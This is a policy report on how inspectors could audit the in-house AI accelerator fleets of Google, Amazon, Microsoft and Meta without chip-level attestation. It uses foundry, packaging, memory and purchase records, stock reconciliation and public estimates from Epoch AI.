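# Auditing hyperscalers' in-house AI accelerator fleets without chip-level attestation

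## What is an in-house accelerator fleet, and what would an audit have to establish?

An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators, Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), are merchant chips, which Nvidia designs to sell and many different buyers use in their data centers. An in-house accelerator is one that a company designs for its own data centers. This report concerns the in-house accelerators of four hyperscalers, which are companies that run data centers at the largest scale. Google has the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia, and Meta has the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). A company's in-house fleet is all the accelerators of its own design that it owns, wherever they are.

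Computing power is one of the main inputs to AI, so a government that wants to regulate AI may want to know how many of these chips exist, where they are and what they are used for. An audit is an attempt to find out without relying only on the company's word. The company under audit is the operator, and whoever checks it is the inspector, who might work for a regulator, an accredited private auditor or an international body. The inspector starts from a declaration, which is the operator's own statement of how many accelerators it has, where they are and how it uses them.

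"In-house" refers to design and ownership, since none of the four companies manufactures its own chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates all of them, Broadcom and MediaTek help design the latest TPU, and Marvell helps design Trainium and Maia. The chips do different jobs. Google trains and runs its models on TPUs and rents TPUs to others. By October 2025, the AI developer Anthropic was using roughly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single campus in Indiana. Meta uses MTIA mainly for inference (running a finished model) and trains its largest models on Nvidia hardware. Maia has been the smallest of these efforts, but according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026), Microsoft has announced that from 2027 it will be the main hardware for running AI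 across its products, in quantities that draw several gigawatts.

For an inspector, in-house accelerators differ from merchant chips mainly in who has information about them. Nvidia designs GPUs that other companies run, and it reports its sales to shareholders. Google both designs and runs the TPUs in its data centers. The last independent party to have counted those chips is a supplier, and all later records of them are Google's own.

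This distinction is becoming less clear. In the second quarter of 2026, Google delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers for the first time, though it still keeps most of them for its own use or for rental through its cloud (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). By October, Google Cloud's chief executive was telling investors about TPU systems for customers' sites and for other cloud providers (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Oracle will offer TPUs on its cloud in 2027, according to Hale (2026, *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*). Meta already runs AI services on TPUs (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). OpenAI may buy some too, though The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy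 Google’s AI Chips* relies on one unnamed person. Amazon intends to sell its Trainium chips directly to customers in late 2027 (TechSpot, 2026, *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*).

A TPU sold to a bank for its own data center is in effect a merchant chip, so the existing literature on export controls, which deals with sold chips, applies to it fairly directly. Such sales complicate an audit of the chips the hyperscaler keeps, because it can claim to have sold any chip the inspector cannot find. The inspector can check that claim against the buyer's records.

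### How large the fleets are

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that infers ownership from company disclosures, analysts' figures and capital spending. It counts in H100-equivalents, which express any accelerator's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first in the world, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Google's in-house TPUs account for almost 4 million of those, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together held 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All but Google got most of their AI computing power from Nvidia.

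An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, so an inspector who counts the chips in a data hall still has to convert the count into that unit. Epoch AI converts between chips by their highest rated speed on 8-bit numbers. According to Tom's Hardware, Google's Ironwood TPU does 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second and Amazon's Trainium3 does 2,517 trillion, so one Ironwood counts as about 1.8 Trainium3 chips. "Almost 4 million H100-equivalents" therefore does not mean almost 4 million TPUs. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

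These figures omit two of the four in-house fleets, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA, because Epoch AI considers their production far smaller than Google's and Amazon's. That was reasonable at the end of 2025 but will be less so if Microsoft carries out its plans for 2027. The figures also count chips by owner, and most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). For example, the Trainium chips that Anthropic uses count toward Amazon's total.

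The fleets are growing so fast that any count is soon out of date. Amazon (2026) announced with its first-quarter results that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, over half of them Trainium and the rest from other designers. In October its chief executive told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or some 6,200 a day (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, a declaration that was accurate on a Monday would be about 43,000 chips short a week later, even if nobody had hidden anything.

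### What chip-level attestation would supply

Much of the literature on verification discusses methods that use the chip itself. Chip-level attestation is a signed statement about a chip's identity, location or activity, produced by the chip's security features. The chip holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that chip and that nobody has altered the message. If the scheme works, an inspector can identify a chip remotely.

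Verifying a chip's location takes an extra step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which servers at known places around the world send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server receives the reply within a millisecond of sending the challenge, the chip is within 150 kilometers of that server. Timings from several servers narrow down the chip's location. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another device can then answer in its place.

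A commercial product already does something like this. Google's TPU 8tx, announced in November 2026, pairs TPUs with AMD host processors that check each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. The check is meant to reassure customers who put private data or valuable models on someone else's hardware, and it does not give a regulator a list of all TPUs.

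An audit without attestation has to get the same facts from sources other than the chip. The inspector can compare factory and purchase records with the declaration and visit the data centers. Power accounting compares a site's measured electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. A chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held a chip, and where, from manufacture to destruction, partly replaces a location signature. The inspector may also attach off-chip devices, separate meters, sensors or network recorders placed near the accelerators.

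### Number, location and use

In a declaration, the operator states how many accelerators it has, where they are, and what they do. Each claim can be incorrect, meaning that what the operator declared is false, or incomplete, meaning that the operator left something out. Nuclear inspectors have long checked states' declarations of nuclear material for both correctness and completeness.

| Claim | Correct if | Complete if |
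|---|---|---|
| Number | every declared accelerator exists and is of the declared model | the operator owns no others |
| Location | every declared accelerator is at its declared site | no other site holds any, including leased halls, warehouses and customers' premises |
| Use | the declared workloads ran as described, on the declared chips | the chips did no other work |

A declaration can be accurate without being complete. Suppose an operator declares three data halls with 10,000 accelerators in each. Inspectors visit all three, count 30,000 chips, and find that the serial numbers match the operator's list. The operator also leases a fourth hall in another state, with 5,000 accelerators. Every entry in the declaration is true, but it omits one in seven of the operator's chips, and the inspectors would not find them by recounting the three declared halls.

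Revealing undeclared chips would take a figure from outside the declaration, such as a supplier's record of 35,000 chips delivered. An inspector can test whether the declaration is correct by picking entries from the operator's list and checking them in person, but there is no list of undeclared chips to pick from. Scher and Thiergart therefore put more trust in tracking chips through their narrow supply chain than in searching for secret data centers. They would also have inspectors install cameras at declared sites so that chips stay there once counted.

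Attestation would help much more with checking that the operator's list is correct than with checking that it is complete. A signature can show that a declared chip is at its listed location. But a chip that never connects to the inspector's servers produces no signature, and the inspector would not notice the omission without already knowing that the chip exists.

Use is the hardest claim to check, and it depends on the other two. The usual approach, compute accounting, checks whether the declared workloads explain all the chip-hours a fleet could have supplied. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register (for instance by re-running some of the workloads), and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The 30,000 accelerators in the example supply 21.6 million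 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified workloads account for 20 million, the remaining 1.6 million are equivalent to about 2,200 chips working all month. Those chips may have been idle, broken or doing other work. Because the chip count missed the leased hall, the calculation also omits that hall's 3.6 million chip-hours, and the true unexplained total is 5.2 million.

### What the audit is for

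How good the evidence has to be depends on who might cheat and how much the cheating would matter. Both differ a good deal between audits for domestic safety regulation, export-control enforcement, and international agreements.

Under domestic safety regulation, the likely adversary is a company with something to gain from understating what it does. It has money and expertise, but also employees who might talk, suppliers with their own records, and a government that can fine it. Suppose the rule covers any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Ironwood TPU working at 40% of its 8-bit peak does about 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so 5,000 of them in a secret hall would need four months to exceed the threshold, while a declared block of 100,000 would need six days. An operator that wanted to evade the rule would do better to misdescribe what some of its declared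 chips were doing than to build a hidden site, because construction involves many witnesses. An error of a percent or two in the chip count is probably tolerable, but a week of unexplained activity on a large cluster is not.

Export enforcement is about whether chips have reached someone who is not allowed to have them, so location matters most. The adversary is typically a smuggler or a front company, and the operator may be its victim or merely careless. The quantities are small beside a hyperscaler's fleet. Epoch AI cites an estimate, which it calls significantly uncertain, that over 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even if all of them had been H100s, they would equal only about 2.5% of Google's TPU capacity, though by Epoch's totals that is still about a tenth of all the AI computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. An inspector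 who knew the size of Google's fleet to within 5% could still miss a diversion on that scale, so enforcement needs a record of particular chips and consignments.

The smuggling estimate covers merchant chips, which pass through resellers, so it is a poor guide to how often TPUs would go missing from Google's own data centers. TPUs are probably less attractive to steal. Haranas reports that Google sells them as assembled systems with their own compilers, system software and optical networking, and bare chips would be of limited use without the rest. The risk grows as Google supplies complete systems to outside customers.

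An audit under an international agreement needs the smallest margin of error and must withstand the strongest adversary. Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced state is trying to defeat the inspectors, perhaps with the operator's help. Such a state could build secret sites and order suppliers to falsify their records. It could also split one large training run across many sites, so they suggest that even relatively small data centers may need monitoring. Their example of a small-to-medium amount of compute is 5,000 chips. In a fleet of 4 million chips, a count accurate to 1% could miss 40,000, enough for eight sites of that size.

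Most of the verification literature assumes this last adversary. Scher and Thiergart think many of their mechanisms would also work for domestic rules, but they leave the analysis of domestic regulation and less capable adversaries to future work. Their positive findings should apply to a company's fleet if the regulator gets the access that a treaty would grant, but their negative findings need to be re-examined. For example, they doubt that power consumption and similar outside measurements can reveal what a chip is doing when a state is working to disguise it. A company may find this disguise much harder, because it would have to deceive its own engineers, its electricity supplier and its auditors.

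## How many chips do foundry, packaging and memory records show were made?

The factories make the first count of in-house accelerators that does not depend on what the operator reports. Several companies handle a TPU before Google receives it, and each keeps records, mainly to bill its customer and to find out why chips fail.

### The production chain

Production starts with a design partner, such as Broadcom for the TPU or Marvell for Trainium. The partner helps prepare the operator's design for manufacturing and may also manage production. Outside partners hold finished TPU and Trainium chips until shipment, as Epoch AI points out, so unshipped chips do not appear in Google's or Amazon's accounts.

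TSMC then makes the wafers, silicon discs 30 centimeters across. Each carries dozens of identical dies, the small rectangles of circuitry that do the computing. TSMC or a contractor tests the dies, cuts up the wafer and discards the dies that failed. Meanwhile SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the dies fast enough to keep them computing.

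Advanced packaging joins the dies to the memory. In TSMC's process, called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Google's Ironwood TPU has two main dies and 192 gigabytes of HBM in each package, according to Tom's Hardware. After a final test, a contract manufacturer installs the working packages in servers. Each step would ordinarily leave a record of its own:

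| Step | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | orders to the foundry, by product | design partner or operator |
| Wafer fabrication | wafers started, finished and scrapped | TSMC |
| Die test | dies passed and failed on each wafer | TSMC or a testing firm |
| Memory | HBM shipped, by customer | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | dies and memory received; packages started, finished and scrapped | TSMC or an outside packaging firm |
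| Final test | result for each serial number | packaging or testing firm |
| Server assembly | chips received and the boards they went into | contract manufacturer |

### The production balance

From the wafer records alone, an inspector can estimate the number of finished chips with a production balance:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield

Die yield is the share of dies that pass their test, and packaging yield is the share of packages that survive assembly. Suppose TSMC makes 10,000 wafers for an accelerator, with 60 dies on each, for a total of 600,000 dies. At a die yield of 75%, 450,000 dies work, which is enough for 225,000 packages with two dies each. A packaging yield of 95% then leaves 213,750 finished chips.

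The inspector can calculate the dies per wafer from the die size, so most of the uncertainty is in the die yield. If the inspector knows the yield is between 70% and 80%, the estimate is between 199,500 and 228,000 chips. Without that knowledge, the range is wider. Epoch AI puts typical die yields for advanced chips between 50% and 85%, with lower yields for larger dies, so the same wafers could make between 142,500 and 242,250 chips.

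Yield is also the obvious figure to falsify. If the true die yield is 75% but the records show 70%, 14,250 working chips go uncounted and the remaining figures still agree with each other.

Counting later in the process avoids most of this. The number of packages started, 225,000 in the example, already reflects the die yield. Epoch AI puts the packaging yield for the type of CoWoS used in TPUs and Trainium at 95% to 99%, so those packages would become 213,750 to 222,750 chips, a range of 9,000. With a list of the packages that passed their final test, the inspector counts serial numbers and needs no yield figure. The remaining errors are mostly clerical. For instance, a package that fails, is reworked and then passes has two entries in the test log but is only one chip.

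The final count covers only plants the inspector knows about, and a foundry may send bare dies elsewhere for packaging. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, warned in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that customers could divert such dies and package them into more powerful products than the foundry had been led to expect. The inspector therefore still needs the wafer count to check that no dies left the line early. In the example, all 600,000 dies must be accounted for, with 427,500 in finished chips, 22,500 in failed packages and 150,000 that failed their own test. If the test records show 450,000 good dies but the packaging plants received only 440,000, the missing 10,000 could have become 4,750 chips.

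Scrap needs watching for the same reason. The 11,250 failed packages in the example would be enough for two of Scher and Thiergart's 5,000-chip sites, and a package marked as failed may still work. An inspector could retest a random sample and watch the plant destroy the rest. If 1,000 of the 11,250 worked, a sample of 50 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one.

Memory makers' records provide another count, independent of the foundry and packaging companies. At 192 gigabytes each, 225,000 packages use 43.2 million gigabytes of HBM. If the records show 45.1 million gigabytes delivered for this accelerator, the difference is enough for about 10,000 more packages. Buyers order scarce memory early, so the extra may only be a stockpile, and the inspector would have to check whether it is still in a warehouse.

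An honest operator whose shipments are growing can also seem to be hiding chips. Epoch AI assumes that accelerators ship about ten weeks after their wafers are finished, so ten-thirteenths of the chips shipped in a quarter come from wafers finished in the previous one. It estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 shipments totaled 335,000 in the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. On those figures, the wafers TSMC finished in the last quarter of 2025 were enough for about 377,000 chips, 42,000 more than shipped. An inspector who compared the two totals directly would conclude that one chip in nine was missing, when those chips were still in production. The inspector therefore has to count unfinished and unshipped chips at the start and end of each period.

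### What outsiders can estimate

Without access to these records, outsiders have to estimate. The AI Chip Components model, from Epoch AI, does so in detail for 2024 and 2025. It runs the production balance backwards, starting from an estimate of chips sold that rests partly on company revenue. The model moves those chips back in time to allow for production and then works out what they must have used:

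logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

memory cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The dies-per-wafer figure in the first formula already accounts for accelerators with more than one die. The packaging wafers in the second formula are separate wafers that carry the wiring layer in CoWoS. All three formulas divide by the packaging yield because a failed package wastes its dies and memory.

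The other half of the model estimates total supply. Epoch AI estimates the number of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's reported revenue from each manufacturing process by an assumed price per wafer. TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometer wafers was $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which is equivalent to about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the model interpolates between analysts' year-end figures, which range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025.

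Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing yields, prices and other quantities at random from assumed ranges. It publishes the middle 90% of the results as its interval. This interval is only as reliable as the assumed ranges, and some of those are wide. For example, one input is the number of TPUs shipped in the first quarter of 2026, which has a central estimate of 441,000 and a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

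Cross-checks of Epoch AI's model are fairly encouraging. Epoch estimates that TPUs used 81,000 packaging wafers in 2025, and Global Semi Research puts the figure at about 80,000. JP Morgan's figures are higher, at 96,000 for 2025 and 70,000 for 2024, compared with Epoch's 51,000 for 2024. Some of that gap may come from chips that aren't TPUs, because JP Morgan attributes the wafers to Broadcom, which also designs accelerators for Meta. JP Morgan has not published its method. These analysts probably rely on many of the same company statements and supply-chain reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent counts would be.

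For an audit, the more serious limitation is that the number of chips is an input to the model. If Google had taken 50,000 extra TPUs that did not appear in any company's reported revenue, the estimate of Google's wafers would not change. The extra chips could show up only in the remainder, which is the supply left after the model subtracts its estimates for the four designers it tracks (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon). In 2025 that remainder was about 13% of TSMC's packaging capacity, or some 84,000 wafers by Epoch AI's figures, slightly more than all of Google's TPUs used. It includes Microsoft's and Meta's accelerators, idle capacity and the model's errors.

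A very large diversion might still be visible. In the last quarter of 2024, the remainder for memory rose to 36% of world supply, or about $2.65 billion of HBM, while Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling it ahead of US export controls. But Epoch AI could interpret that rise because other analysts had reported the stockpiling.

An inspector with access to the suppliers' records could replace most of these assumptions. TSMC knows how many wafers it finished for each product, so the inspector would not need to infer the number from revenue. TSMC or its testing contractors also know the yield of each wafer. The partners that hold finished chips for Google and Amazon could supply the stock figures missing from the model. Epoch AI thinks that leaving these out makes the model understate both companies' use of components. The inspector could also get figures for Microsoft and Meta. The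 test records would identify individual chips, whereas the model produces quarterly totals that Epoch AI considers less reliable than the annual ones.

### Does the narrow supply chain make counting easy?

Scher and Thiergart consider new chips comparatively easy to track because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make a similar argument in *How to Catch a GPU*, citing TSMC's dominance of advanced packaging, the small number of HBM makers, and ASML's monopoly on the lithography machines needed for advanced fabrication. They think governments could track every new accelerator from fabrication onward and, in the worst case, halt production. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

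On the technical side I find little to dispute except the choice of factory.

Few plants fabricate accelerators, but an inspector there would have to pick accelerator wafers out of a much larger flow of wafers for phones and other products. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, with Nvidia accounting for nearly three-quarters of that. The same four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, so most of the work on those lines is accelerators.

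The Bureau of Industry and Security's original list of approved packaging and testing firms has 24 names, so "fewer than 20 facilities" covers only fabrication, not packaging and testing. Few of the 24 may ever handle a TPU, but the inspector would have to find out which ones do.

Proposals for inspecting the plants borrow heavily from arms control. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest site visits to determine how many chips a plant makes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a fuller scheme, as a hypothetical rather than a policy suggestion. The plant would file regular accounts of its chips and chip-making machines. Inspectors would check that the building matched its declared design, look for undeclared machines, put instruments on the production line and continuously monitor what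 passed through the gates. The instruments and gate monitoring matter most for counting chips, because their figures do not depend on the plant's bookkeeping.

Scher and Thiergart would add cameras, employee interviews and stock audits, and they estimate that such inspections could be in place in less than a year. That estimate assumes political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. An auditor checking one company's fleet under domestic law would have much less political support.

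Jurisdiction is the most obvious difficulty, because much of the production is in Taiwan and South Korea, where a US regulator cannot simply send inspectors. The regulator has some influence over TSMC, because US export law covers many foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. When new US rules took effect in November 2026, TSMC said it would comply where they applied, and it is halting some Chinese orders unless customers obtain US licenses, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). A duty to report production figures therefore looks more attainable than a right to inspect the plants.

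A similar duty already exists. Under the 2025 rule, foundries send the Bureau of Industry and Security a quarterly report on the advanced chips they sell for "authorized" designers, including product names and quantities. These designers are mostly companies from Taiwan and US-friendly countries that the government has not yet fully vetted. The duty does not cover "approved" designers, and the original approved list includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. The US government therefore receives no production figures for the four in-house fleets through these reports.

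The exemption is reasonable given the rule's purpose, which is to stop designers from misdescribing chips meant for China, but an audit would need to remove it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose reporting requirements on approved designers that raise national security or foreign policy concerns, though an ordinary fleet audit probably would not qualify. The existing reports will probably cover fewer companies over time, because foundries stop reporting on a designer once it is approved. The Bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives authorized designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval.

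In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Harithas doubt that the agency has the capacity to track advanced chips worldwide from company reports. Tracking four operators' chips would be much less work, but someone would still have to check the figures.

Contracts can forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design files, but an auditor can count wafers or serial numbers without them. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when the customer's name is false. According to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that passed them on to Huawei. TSMC's wafer count may have been accurate even though it attributed the wafers to the wrong customer. A hyperscaler that ordered extra accelerators through a front company would probably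 have to use the same design for both orders, and an inspector could discover the match if the foundry's contracts allowed the designs to be compared.

Supplier totals can also be hard to assign to one operator, because operators may share a supplier or use several. Tom's Hardware puts Broadcom's share of CoWoS capacity at about 150,000 wafers, but Broadcom has six major customers for custom accelerators, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. To find Google's total, the inspector would have to split Broadcom's orders by product and add any that MediaTek placed for Google.

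Monitoring that starts today misses the chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that there were millions of them and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public estimates trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. The gap should be easier to close for in-house accelerators than for merchant chips. Google did not deliver TPUs to customers' own data centers until 2026, so old production records would give a good first estimate of how many TPUs Google received.

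Those records would not have to go back far. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 shipments grew by about 17% a quarter during 2025. If an operator's output had always grown at that rate, the last three years of production would account for 85% of all the chips it had received. The total would still be an upper limit on the present fleet, because some chips will since have failed, been scrapped or changed owners, which factory records would not show.

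## What can purchase records and company accounts show about the number of chips owned?

The operator's own books continue from where the factory records stop, covering what it paid for, what arrived, where it installed each machine and what it later scrapped. Because the operator wrote them, their value to an inspector depends mostly on how much of them other companies' records confirm.

### The paper trail of an in-house chip

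Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI. Google therefore receives invoices for the chips, although it issues none when it installs them in its own data centers. Amazon owns a chip design company, Annapurna Labs, and Amazon's outside design partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU. More of Amazon's spending may therefore appear as payments to the foundry, memory makers and server assemblers.

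Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, but an auditor couldn't work out the number of MTIA chips from that figure without knowing the price per chip and what else Meta bought. Invoices are more useful because they normally list part numbers and quantities.

After delivery, each chip should appear in the asset register, the company's list of the equipment it owns. If the register lists a whole server or rack as one item, the inspector also needs to know how many chips each contains. A depreciation schedule spreads the cost over the years the company expects to use the equipment. A chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero, so the inspector should count machines regardless of book value. Repair and disposal records cover chips that leave the fleet.

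All four operators are US-listed companies, which already have to keep most of these records. The securities statute, as reproduced by Justia, requires records that reflect transactions and disposals of assets "in reasonable detail". It also requires companies to compare "at reasonable intervals" the assets in their records with those that exist. Each operator should therefore have results from its own checks that an inspector could request. However, the statute does not specify how often a company must check or whether it must count individual chips.

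Export rules are less helpful. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires these logs and twice-yearly reports from data centers with special authorization to receive controlled chips. A fleet audit could adopt the same requirement.

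### Reconciling the stock

The basic check is the same for accelerators as for any other equipment:

opening stock + chips received − chips retired = closing stock

Suppose an operator's books show 400,000 accelerators at the start of the year, 300,000 received and 20,000 retired. The closing stock should be 680,000. But the operator can make these figures agree however many chips it has, because a chip it never records is missing from both the receipts and the closing stock. An auditor could find the omission only by comparing the books with the suppliers' delivery figures.

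In this example, the suppliers' records show 312,000 chips shipped, 12,000 more than the operator recorded. The operator receives about that many every two weeks, so the missing chips may have been in transit on December 31, in which case they should appear in the January receipts. Some may be warranty replacements, which the suppliers counted as shipments and the operator counted as repairs. If neither explanation is right, the inspector has to find out where the suppliers sent the missing chips.

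| Mismatch | Ordinary explanation | Explanation that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers shipped more chips than the operator received | transit at year-end, warranty replacements | deliveries to an undeclared site or an affiliate |
| The operator received more than the suppliers shipped | returned chips booked in twice | a supplier the inspector does not know about |
| Payments exceed price × quantity | design fees, deposits on future orders | extra chips invoiced under another description |
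| Retirements exceed disposal receipts | chips waiting for the recycler | chips still working elsewhere |
| The register lists more chips than inspectors find | spares in storage, chips under repair | chips moved or sold without a record |

If the suppliers record serial numbers, the inspector can compare their full lists with the operator's register by computer. Every number shipped should appear in the register as either active or retired. Missing numbers identify chips that the operator might have left out, which the inspector could not find from a declaration alone.

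The inspector should get suppliers' records directly from the suppliers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing US-listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, ranks evidence from an independent source above a company's internal evidence, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. Under a new paragraph of the standard, an auditor who receives a supplier's electronic documents through the company should check whether the company altered them, or test the controls meant to prevent this. The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so companies that use the calendar year will first be audited under it for 2026.

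Suppliers' delivery records can't reveal false retirements, because they match the operator's books. Failure rates give a rough check. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the operator in the example, with an average of 540,000 chips, would replace about 2,400 a year. The study's rate is based on only about five replacements a year, and TPUs may fail more or less often, but 20,000 retirements would need another explanation, such as the scrapping of an old generation. The inspector could then ask for the recycler's receipts. Governments could check retirements more directly by buying broken chips at a reduced price and certifying their destruction, as a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides.

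The first audit starts from an opening stock that nobody has verified. If that figure omits 30,000 chips, every later balance will too, even if the operator records each new delivery correctly. The proposed treaty would deal with this by collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also envisages a census based on chip makers' records, and expects very high coverage because a few large companies hold most of the chips.

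Both proposals are meant for merchant chips. The company that designs an in-house accelerator also owns it, so the census would have to use the suppliers' records instead.

Most TPUs never pass through distributors or resellers, where Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every merchant chip. Responsibility for a diverted chip is also easier to assign. Under the chain of custody in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), it falls on the latest recorded holder, which for an in-house accelerator is nearly always the operator, from delivery until the operator can document a sale or disposal.

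### How close outsiders get

Outsiders have neither the operator's register nor the suppliers' invoices, so they work mainly from published revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the most detailed public attempt, estimates deliveries, which correspond to "chips received" in the equation. It does not subtract retired chips, and some of the chips it counts may not yet be running. To estimate ownership, Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, and it plans to revisit this as TPUs go to outside customers.

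For TPUs, the calculation is:

TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × custom accelerators' share × Google's share ÷ average price

Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of that share, so Google spent roughly $12 billion. Other analysts estimate $11 billion to $13 billion.

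The price is harder to establish. Epoch AI adds up the costs of the dies, memory, packaging and supporting hardware, then adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as gross profit, a chip that costs it $1,000 sells for $2,500. But the margin could plausibly be between 50% and 65%, which puts the price of the same chip between $2,000 and about $2,860. Epoch AI estimates that Ironwood's price is between $9,800 and $14,700, with a median of $12,000, and that the price of the older and simpler TPU v6e is between $3,400 and $5,000, with a median of $4,100.

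Google's $12 billion would buy about 1 million Ironwoods or 2.9 million v6e chips. The estimated number of chips therefore depends heavily on how many of each Broadcom delivered, which Epoch AI infers from product announcements and conversations with experts. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about this mix and about Broadcom's margins. It reported that its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only about 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%. An inspector who counted every chip correctly could still misjudge the fleet's computing power by misidentifying the chip models.

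In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The interval for Google's total TPU stock, 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, is narrower, probably because errors in individual quarters partly cancel out.

Epoch AI is least confident about Trainium, because its central estimates depend on indirect evidence and few analysts cover the chip. Amazon does not publish quarterly Trainium revenue, so Epoch AI could not estimate the number of chips by dividing revenue by price. It started instead from its estimate that about a million Trainium2 chips were running at two large campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, at the end of 2025. It assumed that these were 70% to 85% of the Trainium2 chips Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing a million by the midpoint of each range gives a total of about 1.7 million. Epoch AI's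 full model gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million.

Epoch AI's published estimate, from January 2026, was higher, at 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and in March Epoch AI adopted that figure, lowering its estimate by 1.1 million.

Even the new figure is approximate. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and it is unclear whether Amazon was counting at the end of December or in early February. Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way. It leaves the newer Trainium3 out of its model for lack of evidence, and its figures for Amazon's older chips delivered in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million. A worse problem for an audit is that the 1.4 million figure comes from Amazon, so it cannot be used to check Amazon. The independent evidence is the estimate from the two campuses, which fits 1.4 million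 chips about as well as 2.5 million.

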